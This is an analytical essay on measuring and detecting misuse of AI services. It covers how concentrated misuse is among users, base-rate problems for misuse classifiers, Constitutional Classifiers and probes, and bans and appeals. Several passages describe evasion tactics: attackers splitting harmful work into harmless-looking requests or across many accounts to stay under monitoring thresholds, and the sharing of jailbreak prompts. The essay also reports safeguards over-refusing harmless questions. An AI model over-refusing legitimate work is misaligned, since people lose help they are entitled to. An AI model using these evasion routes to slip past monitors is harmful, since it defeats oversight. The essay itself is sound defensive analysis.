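| Adult requests on Civitai | 49% |
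| Deepfake videos on Bilibili | 49% |

These figures are very similar, and all are well below the popular figure of 80%. But safe-for-work requests were nearly as concentrated as deepfake requests, so the concentration may mostly reflect how people use Civitai in general. The deepfake figure also includes many requests that did limited harm. Ghosh and colleagues classified only 24 of the 323 requests as explicit, and a few people claimed they wanted pictures of themselves.

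The supply of deepfake tools looks more concentrated. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models on Civitai that were tagged as producing images of celebrities, uploaded by 2,804 users. One user uploaded 975 of them. About half of the users (1,397) uploaded only one each, so the other half supplied 96% of the models.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest that banning the most active uploaders could slow the supply. But people had already downloaded the models almost 15 million times, and anyone with a copy can make as many images as they like on their own computer. A few uploaders may therefore supply many people who use the models to humiliate someone. If so, a policy aimed at uploaders would have to take effect before their models spread.

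Other evidence suggests that demand for sexual deepfakes is widespread. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) counted 16,876 requests on the online forum 4chan for AI-generated sexual images of real people, and about three quarters were for people who weren't celebrities. The study didn't count how many people made the requests. One fan can ask for images of fifty actresses, but most people have only a few classmates or former partners they might target, so the large share of non-celebrities suggests that many people each made a few requests, although this is a guess.

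People who share jailbreaks follow a similar pattern. *Do Anything Now* (2023) identified 803 accounts that had posted jailbreak prompts on forums and websites, and 632 of them had done so only once. Another 28 accounts kept at it for more than 100 days and posted nine prompts each on average, or about 250 in total. Removing those 28 would have stopped the most persistent people but left more than twice as many prompts from people who posted just one. (A prompt can also spread by copying, so one post may matter more than fifty others.)

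These studies suggest that AI misuse is about as concentrated as ordinary crime when we count individual acts. They don't support the idea that a tiny group commits nearly all misuse. The evidence is weak, since it comes mostly from a few websites and from kinds of misuse that are easy to observe in public. Concentration could also be very different if we measured harm instead of counting acts.

### Two ways AI could change the curve

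Even a good measurement of how concentrated AI misuse is might not stay accurate for long. AI concentrates misuse when it lets one person do the work of a team, and spreads it across more people when it makes unskilled people capable of attacks.

Suppose that, of 100 misusers, the worst ten do 6 units of harm each and the other 90 do 1 unit each. The worst tenth then do 40% of the harm, which is close to the figure for crime. The table shows what happens if AI lets the worst ten do five times as much harm, if it brings in 200 newcomers who do 1 unit each, or if it does both.

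| | Misusers | Total harm | Share done by the worst tenth | Harm left without the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 | 150 | 40% | 90 |
| The worst ten do five times as much | 100 | 390 | 77% | 90 |
| 200 newcomers arrive | 300 | 350 | 23% | 270 |
| Both | 300 | 590 | 54% | 270 |

In the second row, acting against the few becomes a much better strategy, because it would remove more than three quarters of the harm, while in the third row it becomes a worse one. In the last row, misuse is more concentrated than it was at first, so investigators achieve more by catching the worst tenth, but the harm they can't prevent this way has tripled. Developers would then need to act against the few and also make misuse harder for everyone else.

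There is evidence of both effects. Two examples of greater output per person are the hacktivist who breached 14 organisations and the Chinese app studio whose fake personas sent about 2.4 million messages in two weeks. As evidence of the other effect, Guru and colleagues report that people with little skill now use Claude inside victims' networks, and Anthropic notes that anyone can download software that automates much of an attack. The increase in medium-risk accounts may also mean that the middle of the distribution is becoming more dangerous. But it's impossible to tell from the risk score whether the worst accounts became more harmful even faster, so it's unclear from the data which effect is stronger.

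### The catastrophes nobody has observed

The worst misuse is also the rarest, so the top of the harm distribution is almost impossible to measure. If 99,999 misusers cause $1,000 of damage each and one more causes $10 billion, the 99,999 cause about $100 million in total, and the last one is responsible for 99% of the harm.

Now suppose researchers study 832 of these misusers, chosen at random. The chance that their sample includes the one who did most of the damage is less than 1%. If it doesn't, they will find that everyone in it did $1,000 of damage and wrongly conclude, from accurate data, that harm isn't concentrated at all.

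A larger sample would help only slowly. When an event doesn't occur in a random sample of n people, statisticians can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. If none of 832 misusers has caused a catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as roughly 1 in 280, so up to about 360 of every 100,000 misusers could cause one. The accounts that Guru and colleagues studied weren't a random sample, so even this weak conclusion doesn't follow from their data.

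Biology is the extreme case because the evidence includes no known harm, so nobody can measure how concentrated the harm is. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions in hostile states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have helped someone make a weapon. The company also described five worrying biology cases in detail, but didn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm. Estimates of the expected deaths from bioterrorism, such as Righetti's, have to rely on models and expert judgement.

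Past misuse may also be a poor guide because models keep improving. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the cases in the September report involved Anthropic's strongest models. An attacker who failed with a weaker model would appear in the data as someone who did no damage, but might succeed with a later model.

If AI misuse causes a catastrophe, one person or group will probably have caused nearly all of the harm from misuse that year. But focusing on known misusers might not have prevented it, since whoever was responsible might never have broken a rule before.

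### What developers could publish

AI companies already have much of the data needed to measure how concentrated the more common kinds of misuse are. They could start with a random sample of all their conversations, instead of those that looked suspicious enough to investigate. The system in which Claude assesses conversations after each response could screen the sample first. People would then have to review some of the conversations it labeled harmless to estimate how much misuse it misses.

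A developer could link accounts run by the same operator, as its investigators already do in serious cases, and separate customers who share one account. It could then publish the share of misuse that comes from the most active 1%, 10% and 20% of misusers. It should publish separate figures for fraud, hacking, sexual images and other kinds of misuse, because a combined figure would mostly reflect the most common kind.

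Harm would be harder to measure. A developer could replace a capped score with estimates of the number of victims, the money they lost or the records an attacker stole, giving a range where it isn't sure. It would need help from banks, police and other companies, since it often can't see what happens after a conversation ends. Anthropic, for instance, can't track a propaganda campaign once the material leaves its service. If developers repeated the measurements every six months, they could see whether the curve was becoming steeper or flatter.

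Developers could publish some of this information without exposing individual users. Hicke and Tomlinson protected the privacy of Copilot users by reporting only totals and averages for groups of more than 200 people. A developer that knew of 10,000 misusers could follow the same rule and report on the worst tenth, but not on the worst 1%, which would be only 100 people.

One company's data would still be incomplete, because misusers don't stick to one company's models. The Chinese app studio used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for pictures and suggested replies. Anthropic found the Kenyan marketer through a tip from OpenAI, which had noticed someone returning to its service after being removed. If each company published its own curve, the same person could appear in several as a minor offender. Companies would have to match their records, or let an outside body do it,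 to measure that person's total misuse.

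## Whether the few can be recognised in time

Even a perfect curve of AI misuse would describe only past harm, and to prevent harm a developer has to identify the worst misusers before most of their misuse takes place. Retrospective concentration is the share of past offences committed by the people who, in hindsight, offended most. Prospective concentration is the share of future offences that people identified today will commit. The well-known figures, such as those for Philadelphia's boys, are retrospective. Prospective figures are nearly always lower, partly because some people who look like prolific offenders have only had an unusually active year.

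### Concentration by chance

Suppose 1,000 people all have the same tendency to offend, and each commits one offence a year on average, at random times. The number of offences per person then follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution:

chance of exactly n offences = e^(−λ) × λⁿ / n!

Here λ, the average, is 1. About 368 people commit no offences that year, another 368 commit one, and 264 commit two or more. So 26% of the people commit 63% of the offences (632 of 1,000), even though everyone is equally dangerous.

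A police force that saw these records might set up a special unit to watch the 264. The next year those people would commit about 264 offences, or 26% of the total, just like any other group of that size. The force might credit the unit with the 58% fall in their offences, but the same fall would have happened without it.

To correct for this, criminologists compare the real spread of offences with the spread chance would produce. Greenwood and Turner report arrests for about 2,700 young men over roughly ten years after they left two California youth institutions. The men averaged about 9.5 arrests each, and the last column shows what a Poisson distribution with that average would give.

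| Arrests after release | Share of the men | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | Under 0.01% |
| 1–5 | 26% | 9% |
| 6–10 | 28% | 56% |
| 11–20 | 30% | 35% |
| More than 20 | 9% | 0.1% |

Far too many men had no arrests, and far too many had more than 20, for chance to be the whole explanation. (Some of the extra spread arises because a few men died and others spent long periods in prison.)

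A common way to measure the real differences is to assume that each person has their own underlying rate, and that these rates follow a flexible curve called the gamma distribution. The variance, a standard measure of spread, then has two parts:

variance = λ + λ²/k

The first part comes from chance and the second from real differences between people, which are larger when k is smaller. A rough estimate from the table puts the variance at about 55, of which chance explains only 9.5, so k is about 2. On these assumptions, the tenth of the men with the highest underlying rates accounted for about a quarter of the arrests, well short of a majority. Arrests would probably be more concentrated in a broader group, because all of these men had already been in serious trouble.

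Chance matters more when records are short. The next table returns to 1,000 people who average one offence a year and compares the case where they are all alike with the case where they differ as much as the California men.

| | Everyone has the same rate | Rates differ (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| People with two or more offences in the first year | 26% | 26% |
| Their share of that year's offences | 63% | 70% |
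| Their share of the next year's offences | 26% | 41% |

The first year looks similar in both cases, but identifying the repeat offenders is much more useful in the second case. Even in that case, the group's share drops from 70% to 41%. A developer that estimated the benefit of bans from last year's worst accounts would greatly overestimate it.

### Scales for predicting high-rate offenders

Greenwood and Abrahamse tested their seven-item scale on the same prisoners they had used to build it, and compared its predictions with crimes the men had already committed. Even on this favourable test, about 48% of the men it labelled high-rate were not high-rate offenders by their own account.

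Greenwood and Turner then tried a shortened version of the scale on the young men from the California institutions, using records from the first two years after release to predict arrests in the next two. About 57% of the predicted high-rate offenders turned out not to be among the most frequently arrested. Random labels would have been wrong about 71% of the time, so the scale was better than guessing, but not by much. The 57% isn't strictly comparable with the error rate in the earlier test, which used self-reported crimes instead of arrests. Greenwood and Turner attribute about a third of the loss in accuracy between the two tests to the shorter scale.

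Greenwood and Turner also followed about 200 of the original California prisoners after release, scoring them on all seven items of the scale. The robbers it labelled high-rate had reported committing about three times as many robberies before prison as the others. After release, the high-rate group as a whole averaged 1.1 arrests a year, compared with 0.8 for everyone else. They concluded that differences this modest didn't appear to justify the very different sentences that selective incapacitation would require.

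Offenders also stop committing crimes. The criminologist Jacqueline Cohen pointed out that some proposed sentences for predicted high-rate offenders ran to eight years, while such offenders were estimated to stay active for another five to 15 years on average. Some would therefore have given up crime while still in prison, and the rest of their sentences would have prevented no crimes. Similarly, an AI user may try to write malware for a month and lose interest before anyone reviews the account.

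### Chicago's Strategic Subjects List

In March 2013, the Chicago Police Department drew up a Strategic Subjects List of 426 people it considered at especially high risk of gun violence. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology had supplied the risk scores. For each person, their first model counted how many people arrested with them had later become homicide victims. It also counted victims among people arrested with those associates. The model therefore predicted who would be killed, although the police also wanted to find who would kill. Police staff then adjusted the list using their own intelligence.

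Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated the pilot for Rand in *Predictions put into practice*. The department wouldn't assign people to the list at random, but some people with similar scores were not on it. For comparison, the evaluators started with 17,754 people who had at least one arrest link to a homicide victim. They gave more weight to those who most resembled the listed people in age, race, arrest history and risk score, and adjusted statistically for the remaining differences. They followed both groups for a year, and also examined the city's monthly homicides since 2004.

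People on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed than people in the comparison group. After the launch, the city had about four fewer homicides per month, but the decline had begun months earlier, and the evaluators found no sign that the list had added to it.

The prediction itself had some value. Three of the 426 listed people died by homicide within the year, a rate 233 times that of the average Chicago resident. But 405 people died by homicide in the city over that time, so 402 would still have died if the police had saved everyone on the list.

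The police did little to help the people on the list. District commanders received no specific instructions, and most just told officers to make contact with those listed. The evaluators observed 48 presentations by commanders at police management meetings, and more than two thirds did not mention the list. Listed people were about 50% more likely than the comparison group to have at least one recorded encounter with an officer, but nobody had decided what those encounters were for. The evaluation therefore can't show whether a serious attempt to help these people would have worked.

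Listed people were 2.88 times as likely as the comparison group to be arrested for a shooting. This figure rests on only nine arrests, so the true one could be much lower or higher. The police told Saunders and colleagues that they searched the list for suspects after a shooting. Using a list of likely victims this way raises a civil liberties problem. AI developers could make the same mistake if they build a risk score to choose which accounts to review, and staff later treat a high score as evidence of guilt.

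### A more accurate prediction

Later attempts in Chicago have done better. The list's developers reported that 29% of the top 400 people on a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2022) describes a more careful test by an independent team. The team trained a model on Chicago police records of arrests and victims, using 1,411 facts about each person and their associates, and tested its forecasts on a later period not used in training.

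The model scored 327,181 people. Of the 500 with the highest scores, 83 (16.6%) were shot within the next 18 months, which is 106 times the rate for the whole city. Heller and colleagues estimate that a programme that halved the risk for these 500 people would be worth up to $190,900 per person, because shootings cost society so much.

Yet those 83 people were only 2% of the city's 4,244 shooting victims. The model can find a small group at extraordinary risk, but it misses most of the people who will be shot. When Heller and colleagues widened the group to the 4,244 people with the highest scores, the group included 11.5% of the victims. A third of the victims had no score because they had too little recent contact with the police.

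Better statistical methods would probably not close this gap. The 4,244 people ranked highest by a simple linear model included 443 victims, compared with 486 for the machine-learning model, which used the same information. The amount of recent history on each person seems to matter more. Victims in the machine-learning model's top 4,244 averaged 2.1 arrests in the previous year, while those ranked lower averaged 0.2.

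Heller and colleagues chose to predict who would be shot instead of who would shoot. In the early 2010s, fewer than half of Chicago's homicides and fewer than a tenth of its non-fatal shootings led to an arrest. A model trained on arrests would partly predict whom the police tend to catch, and nobody could check how well it predicted actual shootings. AI developers face the same problem if they train a predictor on the accounts they have banned. It will find more accounts like those, and its measured accuracy will look good even if it misses every careful misuser.

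Predictions can still be useful alongside human judgement. READI Chicago, a programme to reduce gun violence, took referrals from a closely related model and from local outreach workers. Among the men the outreach workers referred, the fall in serious violence came from those the model also rated high-risk. A developer might get a similar benefit by combining its automated flags with tips from other companies, since the two are likely to be wrong in different cases.

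### New accounts and first offences

Chicago's police had up to 20 years of records on the people they scored, but an AI developer may know only a new user's email address, payment method and approximate location. The evidence that would distinguish a misuser from other users doesn't exist until the misuse begins.

If someone offends only once, a developer can recognise them in time only from their preparations. Preparing a biological attack might take weeks, but hacking can be much faster. Anthropic describes an intrusion in which criminals used a single stolen developer token, a kind of digital pass, to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A weekly review of suspicious accounts would have been too slow to stop them.

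The obvious early signs of a dangerous user are weak. In the study of 832 banned accounts, technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the risk score, and Guru and colleagues observe that the highest-risk users often look ordinary in the kind and number of techniques they use. Moving between computers inside a victim's network was a better sign, but an attacker who does this has already broken in. Because the study included only banned accounts, it can't show how many harmless accounts would have the same features.

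### Many accounts, and other people's accounts

A record of past behaviour is useful only if it can be linked to the right person. Suppose a developer investigates any account once it has made five suspicious requests. A misuser who sends 20 from one account will trigger an investigation, but one who sends four from each of five accounts won't. The reseller with more than 20,000 accounts could have kept the number of suspicious requests from each very low.

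An attacker can also exploit someone else's good record. The criminals who had another user's key for about three weeks used it to break into a French retail chain, probe another company's identity system and continue an attack on a charity. Anthropic suspects they were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. Any earlier activity on the key would have been its innocent owner's, so it would not have helped Anthropic recognise the attackers.

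Criminals can steal credentials on a large scale. One suspected affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and keys that programmers had left there. An identity check at sign-up wouldn't stop someone from using stolen credentials, because the real customer would already have passed it. The developer would have to notice a sudden change in how the account was used, which is easier if the account is normally used for the same few tasks every day. An intruder could go unnoticed for much longer in the account of a large company whose staff use a model for many kinds of work.

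### Judging a user over time

A misuser can split harmful work into many requests that each look harmless. The natural defence is to judge the user's activity as a whole, including across separate conversations.

Suppose, for example, that an automated check finds 2% of a harmless user's requests suspicious, and 10% of a misuser's. If the developer flags anyone with at least one suspicious request in their first ten, it will catch 65% of misusers but also flag 18% of harmless users. If it waits for 200 requests and flags anyone with at least ten suspicious ones, it will catch more than 99% of misusers and flag fewer than 1% of harmless users. Waiting improves accuracy even though the check is the same, but the misuser may have finished by the 200th request.

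Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) built and tested a defence of this kind in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They first considered having a classifier review each user's most recent requests, but it can process only a limited number at once, so it misses older warning signs. Their improved version scores every request for suspicion and keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious ones from the user's whole history. Whenever the user sends a new request, a second model assesses whether the saved requests together amount to misuse. If it finds that they do, the system refuses the user's later requests.

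They tested the defence on simulated users with between 10 and 400 requests each. They measured the AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. With the stronger of two judging models, looking at the user's collected requests raised the score from 0.71 to 0.86, so the detector misordered 14% of pairs instead of 29%. With a smaller model trained for the task, the score rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit depends heavily on how well the judging model can connect separate pieces of evidence.

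This is encouraging, especially since the defence needs only one extra model call per request. Models have also improved a great deal since the test, so a newer judge would probably do better. But Brown and colleagues found that false alarms still rose sharply when harmful requests made up a small part of a user's activity. Real misusers also behave less predictably than simulated ones, and they are a far smaller share of users than in the test, so false alarms are a more serious problem in practice.

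The defence also needs each user to have a stable identity, so that the developer can connect one day's requests with the next. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could switch accounts, but argue that the attacker would have to keep finding new payment details and that frequent switching may itself look suspicious. They suggest that developers could make disposable accounts harder to obtain, for example through stronger identity or payment checks.

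Recognising the few also requires stored data. If a developer deletes conversations after 30 days, it will never have more than about a sixth of a project that someone spreads evenly over six months. Keeping only each user's most suspicious requests would let the developer look back further with much less storage. This would protect privacy better than keeping everything, but less than it might seem to, because the requests kept would often be the ones users would least want a stranger to read, such as a novelist's murder plot or a patient's question about overdoses.

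More data doesn't fix every error. The example with 200 requests assumed that all harmless users look suspicious 2% of the time. For a professional who tests companies' defences, the figure might be 10% or more, and watching that person for longer would make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion that they are harmful.

Monitoring has helped to stop real attacks. Brown and colleagues point to the espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025, in which the attackers split their work into requests that each seemed plausible. Anthropic identified and banned the accounts, but only after the attackers had broken into some of their targets.

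How early a developer can act depends partly on what it intends to do. Saunders and colleagues note that false positives matter less when the response is mild and cheap, but can be a huge problem when it is invasive. If a city offers help to all 500 people at the top of Heller's list, it spends money on 417 who would not have been shot in that period. Banning 500 users on equally uncertain evidence would cut off 417 people who would have done nothing wrong, while a stricter refusal boundary would harm them much less.

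## What base rates mean for false alarms

When harmful conversations are very rare, a classifier can judge almost every conversation correctly and still be wrong about almost every one it flags.

### Ninety-five true alarms and 50,000 false ones

If an AI service handles 10 million sessions a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, it has 100 harmful sessions a day. A classifier with 95% recall flags 95 of them. If its false-positive rate is 0.5%, it also flags about 50,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless sessions. Only 95 of the roughly 50,100 alarms are true, so precision is about 0.2%.

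Bayes' rule gives the general formula:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

Improving recall barely raises precision. Catching all 100 harmful sessions would add only five true alarms, and with 50,000 false alarms, precision would still be 0.2%. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.05% helps much more. It cuts false alarms to about 5,000 and raises precision to 1.9%, though there are still about 53 false alarms for every true one.

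The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. Before any alarm, the odds that a session is harmful are 1 to 99,999. An alarm multiplies those odds by recall divided by the false-positive rate, which is 95% / 0.05%, or 1,900. The odds are then about 1,900 to 100,000, a probability of about 1.9%. The alarm is strong evidence, but the starting odds are so low that a flagged session is still very likely to be harmless.

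### Hackers and spies

Computer security researchers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small network with a million log entries and two break-ins a day, each of which leaves traces in ten entries. Even if a detector caught every break-in, only about two thirds of its alarms would be real at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, and only about 2% at a rate of 1 in 1,000. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit such systems.

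The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) applied similar arithmetic to the lie detector tests that government laboratories gave their staff. Its example has 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and assumes a test more accurate than polygraph research supports. The laboratory can set the test to flag more people or fewer.

| Setting | Spies caught | Spies missed | Loyal employees who fail |
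|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Friendly | 2 | 8 | 39 |

The friendly setting correctly classifies more than 99.5% of employees but misses most of the spies. Overall accuracy is nearly useless here, since a test that passed everybody would be right 99.9% of the time.

The Council advised agencies that used the polygraph to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, not as grounds for action against the employee. Doctors sometimes screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests too, but they usually have a more accurate follow-up test, and the polygraph has none. AI developers are better off than those agencies because they can follow up an alarm by examining the rest of the conversation and the account's history.

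### Adding a second check

Suppose the service sends its 5,095 alarms to a second check, which keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones. About 86 true alarms and 50 false ones remain, so precision rises from 1.9% to 63%. However, overall recall falls from 95% to about 86%, because a misuser now escapes if either check misses them.

This result assumes that the two checks' mistakes are independent, which they often aren't. A professional's request for help breaking into a client's server resembles an attack, so if the first check flags it, the second probably will too. If 1,000 of the 5,000 false alarms are of this kind, and the second check flags 30% of those and 1% of the rest, 340 false alarms remain instead of 50, and precision is only 20%.

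Two classifiers are especially likely to share mistakes if a developer trains both on the same examples and shows them the same text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to reduce this overlap at Anthropic, using a probe, a classifier that needs very little compute and works from the protected model's internal activity instead of from the text. The probe's scores correlated less with a separate language-model classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more jailbreaks than combining two classifiers. These results come from attempted jailbreaks, so they show that the two kinds of check miss different attacks, but both may still wrongly flag the same harmless requests. The probe on its own also flagged more harmless scientific questions.

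The best second check uses information the first didn't have, such as months of earlier requests, a tip from another company, or proof that the customer is a testing firm. A human reviewer who sees only the flagged message may well repeat the classifier's mistake. The National Research Council thought a series of different checks could improve security screening, but it found no serious studies of the idea.

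Another option is to wait for more alarms from the same user before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every alarm, which is costly when hackers are rare, and ignoring all alarms. The benefit again depends on whether each alarm adds new evidence. It may not if the user is a penetration tester whose ordinary work keeps setting off the same classifier.

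### The base rate nobody knows

The results depend heavily on the assumed figure of 1 in 100,000. The table keeps recall at 95% and uses the same second check, with independent errors.

| Harmful sessions | Precision at a 0.5% false-positive rate | Precision at 0.05% | Precision at 0.05% with the second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 16% | 66% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.9% | 16% | 94% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 1.9% | 63% |
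| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 15% |

The same alarm could be almost certainly right or almost certainly wrong, depending on how common the misuse is. Fraud is probably much more common than attempts to make biological weapons, so a developer should trust a fraud alarm more than a weapons alarm from an equally good classifier.

Measuring the base rate directly is laborious. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, a developer that reviews 100,000 random sessions expects to find one harmful session and has a 37% chance of finding none. Axelsson also had to guess, because figures on real break-ins were hard to get. A developer can at least work out a ceiling from the share of traffic it flags:

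precision ≤ base rate / share of sessions flagged

If 1 in 100,000 sessions is harmful and a classifier flags 1 in 2,000, at most 2% of the flagged sessions are harmful, even if the classifier catches every harmful session.

### What developers have measured

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how often classifiers interrupt real users. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on examples that a language model wrote from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. Their first prototype was very hard to get past, but it refused too much ordinary traffic to be used in a product. The table shows how later systems compare.

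| System | Subjects covered | Share of use affected |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | About 44% of traffic |
| Improved version | The same | About 1.74% of traffic |
| Improved version with narrower rules | Chemical weapons | 0.38 percentage points more refusals |
| Successor, December 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 0.05% of requests |
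| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Hacking, biology and chemistry, copying the model | Under 5% of sessions |

The 0.38% figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it is a net increase of only about 19 refusals. In automated tests, the same system blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts of types it had not been trained on, while the model without classifiers blocked 14%.

Cunningham and colleagues' successor works in two stages. A probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, and the two scores together decide whether to block. The probe can be oversensitive because its false alarms use some computing time but don't interrupt the user. In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of requests, or fewer than one in a hundred of those the probe had passed on.

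The 0.05% in the earlier example is roughly what a good system achieves after two automated stages, and a developer that wants 63% precision needs another check. The improvement on the 2025 system is also smaller than it seems. Cunningham and colleagues' own implementation of the older design refused 0.073% of requests in production traffic, so the new design reduced refusals by about a third. Its larger advantages were that it cost much less to run and was harder to jailbreak.

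Fable 5's rate appears a hundred times higher than its predecessor's partly because it is measured per session rather than per request, and a session can contain many requests. If a classifier flags 0.05% of requests at random, a session with 50 requests has about a 2.5% chance of at least one flag. Fable 5's classifiers also cover far more subjects. At launch, the model sent nearly all biology questions to a weaker one, mostly by correctly applying a rule so broad that it caught harmless people. Other fallbacks were harder to excuse, such as when a writer for Understanding AI asked "What is protein?" and got the weaker model, though the same question worked soon afterwards.

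Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Fortune (2026).

Anthropic's August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. If the classifier still caught as much misuse, the remaining alarms would be more than six times as likely to be true, but Anthropic doesn't report what share of misuse it catches. Fable 5.1 later had 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, though Anthropic attributes part of that drop to the rule change that let the model look for software flaws.

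Outsiders can't easily check any of these rates. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) tested 11 systems, including commercial filters and general-purpose models asked to judge whether a prompt was harmful. They could not test the monitors that large AI companies use internally. False-positive rates ranged from 0% to 18.9%. The filter with no false positives caught almost none of the harmful questions that people asked directly, so a low false-positive rate is little use without knowing what share of harmful prompts the filter catches. GPT-4, now a very old model, wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless prompts, which would produce 150,000 false alarms a day for the service in the example.

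Hash-matching is one of a few kinds of check that largely avoid the problem. It compares an uploaded image with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images, so an innocent photograph will almost never match. It produced 12,614 of the 15,079 child safety reports that Anthropic made in the first half of 2026. Hash-matching can't identify a new cyberattack, because there can be no list of fingerprints to compare it with.

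### Bans and appeals

Figures on bans give another, much rougher, indication of how often developers ban accounts by mistake. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, which is 10.6% of appeals but only 0.4% of bans.

If those 42,000 were the only mistakes, Anthropic's bans were extremely accurate, but if people who didn't appeal had just as good a case as those who did, about 1.2 million bans were wrong. The true number is probably much closer to 42,000, because someone running thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal every ban. But some innocent users will have given up or opened an account with another company, and Anthropic may have rejected some good appeals, so neither figure is reliable.

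No AI Lockout, a campaign site that collects such figures, lists 1.45 million Anthropic bans for the second half of 2025, with 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. About 3% of appeals succeeded, down from about 4% in the second half of 2024, according to Anthropic (2025). Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts in the later period, and the lower rate may reflect a change in how often it made mistakes or in how readily it admitted them.

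None of this measures the precision of a misuse classifier. Anthropic also bans people for opening an account from an unsupported country or breaking its terms of service, and these are presumably far more common than attempts to build weapons. A developer could be right about nearly all of 11.4 million bans and still be wrong about most of the few that concern weapons. Separate figures for each type of ban would be much more useful.

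OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports government requests for data and 126,597 child safety reports for the first half of 2026, but those figures don't show how often the company bans the wrong people. Its mistakes can also affect many people at once. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a staff member mentions a mass suspension of accounts on 5 July 2026 that the company later reported as resolved.

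### When an uncertain alarm justifies action

Whether a precision of 1.9% is good enough depends on what the developer does about the alarm. Let p be the chance that a flagged case is harmful, c the cost of acting wrongly against a harmless user, and L the harm that acting averts when the user is a misuser. Acting does more good than harm on average when:

p × L > (1 − p) × c

Rearranging this gives a threshold for p:

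p > c / (c + L)

Suppose a fallback to a weaker model costs a harmless user $1 of inconvenience and would avert $10 million of harm from a real attacker. The developer should use it whenever the chance of harm exceeds about 1 in 10 million, and even the classifier with 0.2% precision easily meets that threshold. Now suppose a wrongful ban costs the user $500 and a justified one averts $1,000 of fraud. The developer should then ban a user only if the chance of fraud exceeds 500/1,500, or one third. An alarm with 1.9% precision falls far short of this. A second check with independent errors would raise precision to 63%, which is enough, but with the overlapping errors in the earlier example, precision would reach only 20%, still below the threshold.

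These two cases differ in both the cost of a mistake and the harm at stake, so it helps to vary them separately.

| Response | Cost of a wrong action | Harm averted by a right one | Act if the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | $1 | $10 million | 0.00001% |
| Fallback | $1 | $1,000 | 0.1% |
| Ban | $500 | $1,000 | 33% |
| Ban | $500 | $10 million | 0.005% |

The harm is the same in the second and third rows, but an alarm with 1.9% precision justifies the fallback and not the ban. Those rows may be more realistic than they look, even for serious attacks, because L is an average. If only one in 10,000 harmful sessions would have led to $10 million of damage, acting against a harmful session averts $1,000 on average. L is even smaller if some blocked misusers go elsewhere.

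The last row is awkward because it implies that a developer should ban people on very weak evidence whenever the possible harm is large enough. Part of the answer is to count only the harm a ban averts beyond what a milder response would. If the milder response has already averted all but $1,000 of the expected harm, the threshold for adding a ban goes back up to one third.

But a fallback may not work that well, since an attacker who keeps the account can keep looking for a jailbreak. If it leaves $1 million of expected harm, the threshold for a ban is only 0.05%. Following the formula would then mean banning 53 innocent people to stop each misuser, which many people would think unfair even if the calculation were correct. A short suspension while somebody investigates would stop the attacker in the meantime and harm innocent users much less than a ban would.

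For most misuse, a low-precision alarm can justify a fallback, closer monitoring or a review, but not a ban. Automatic bans would also remove a far larger share of harmless users than the false-positive rate for a single session. A harmless user who has 300 sessions a year, with a 0.05% chance of a false alarm in each, has a 14% chance of at least one, so banning people at the first alarm would remove about one in seven such users every year.

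### Whose work looks dangerous

That calculation assumes false alarms are spread evenly, but real ones fall mostly on people whose legitimate work resembles misuse. If security and biology professionals account for 1% of the service's sessions and 60% of its 5,000 false alarms, their false-positive rate is 3%, while everyone else's is about 0.02%. A professional in this group with ten sessions a day has roughly a one in four chance of a false alarm each day, while an accountant may never trigger one.

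The available evidence supports this, although developers don't publish false-alarm rates by profession. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers added more false positives on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic. Anthropic says the high-risk dual-use requests that Fable 5 blocks are part of security professionals' day-to-day work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 fell back to the weaker model on about 8% of tasks in one general ability test, compared with under 5% of ordinary sessions.

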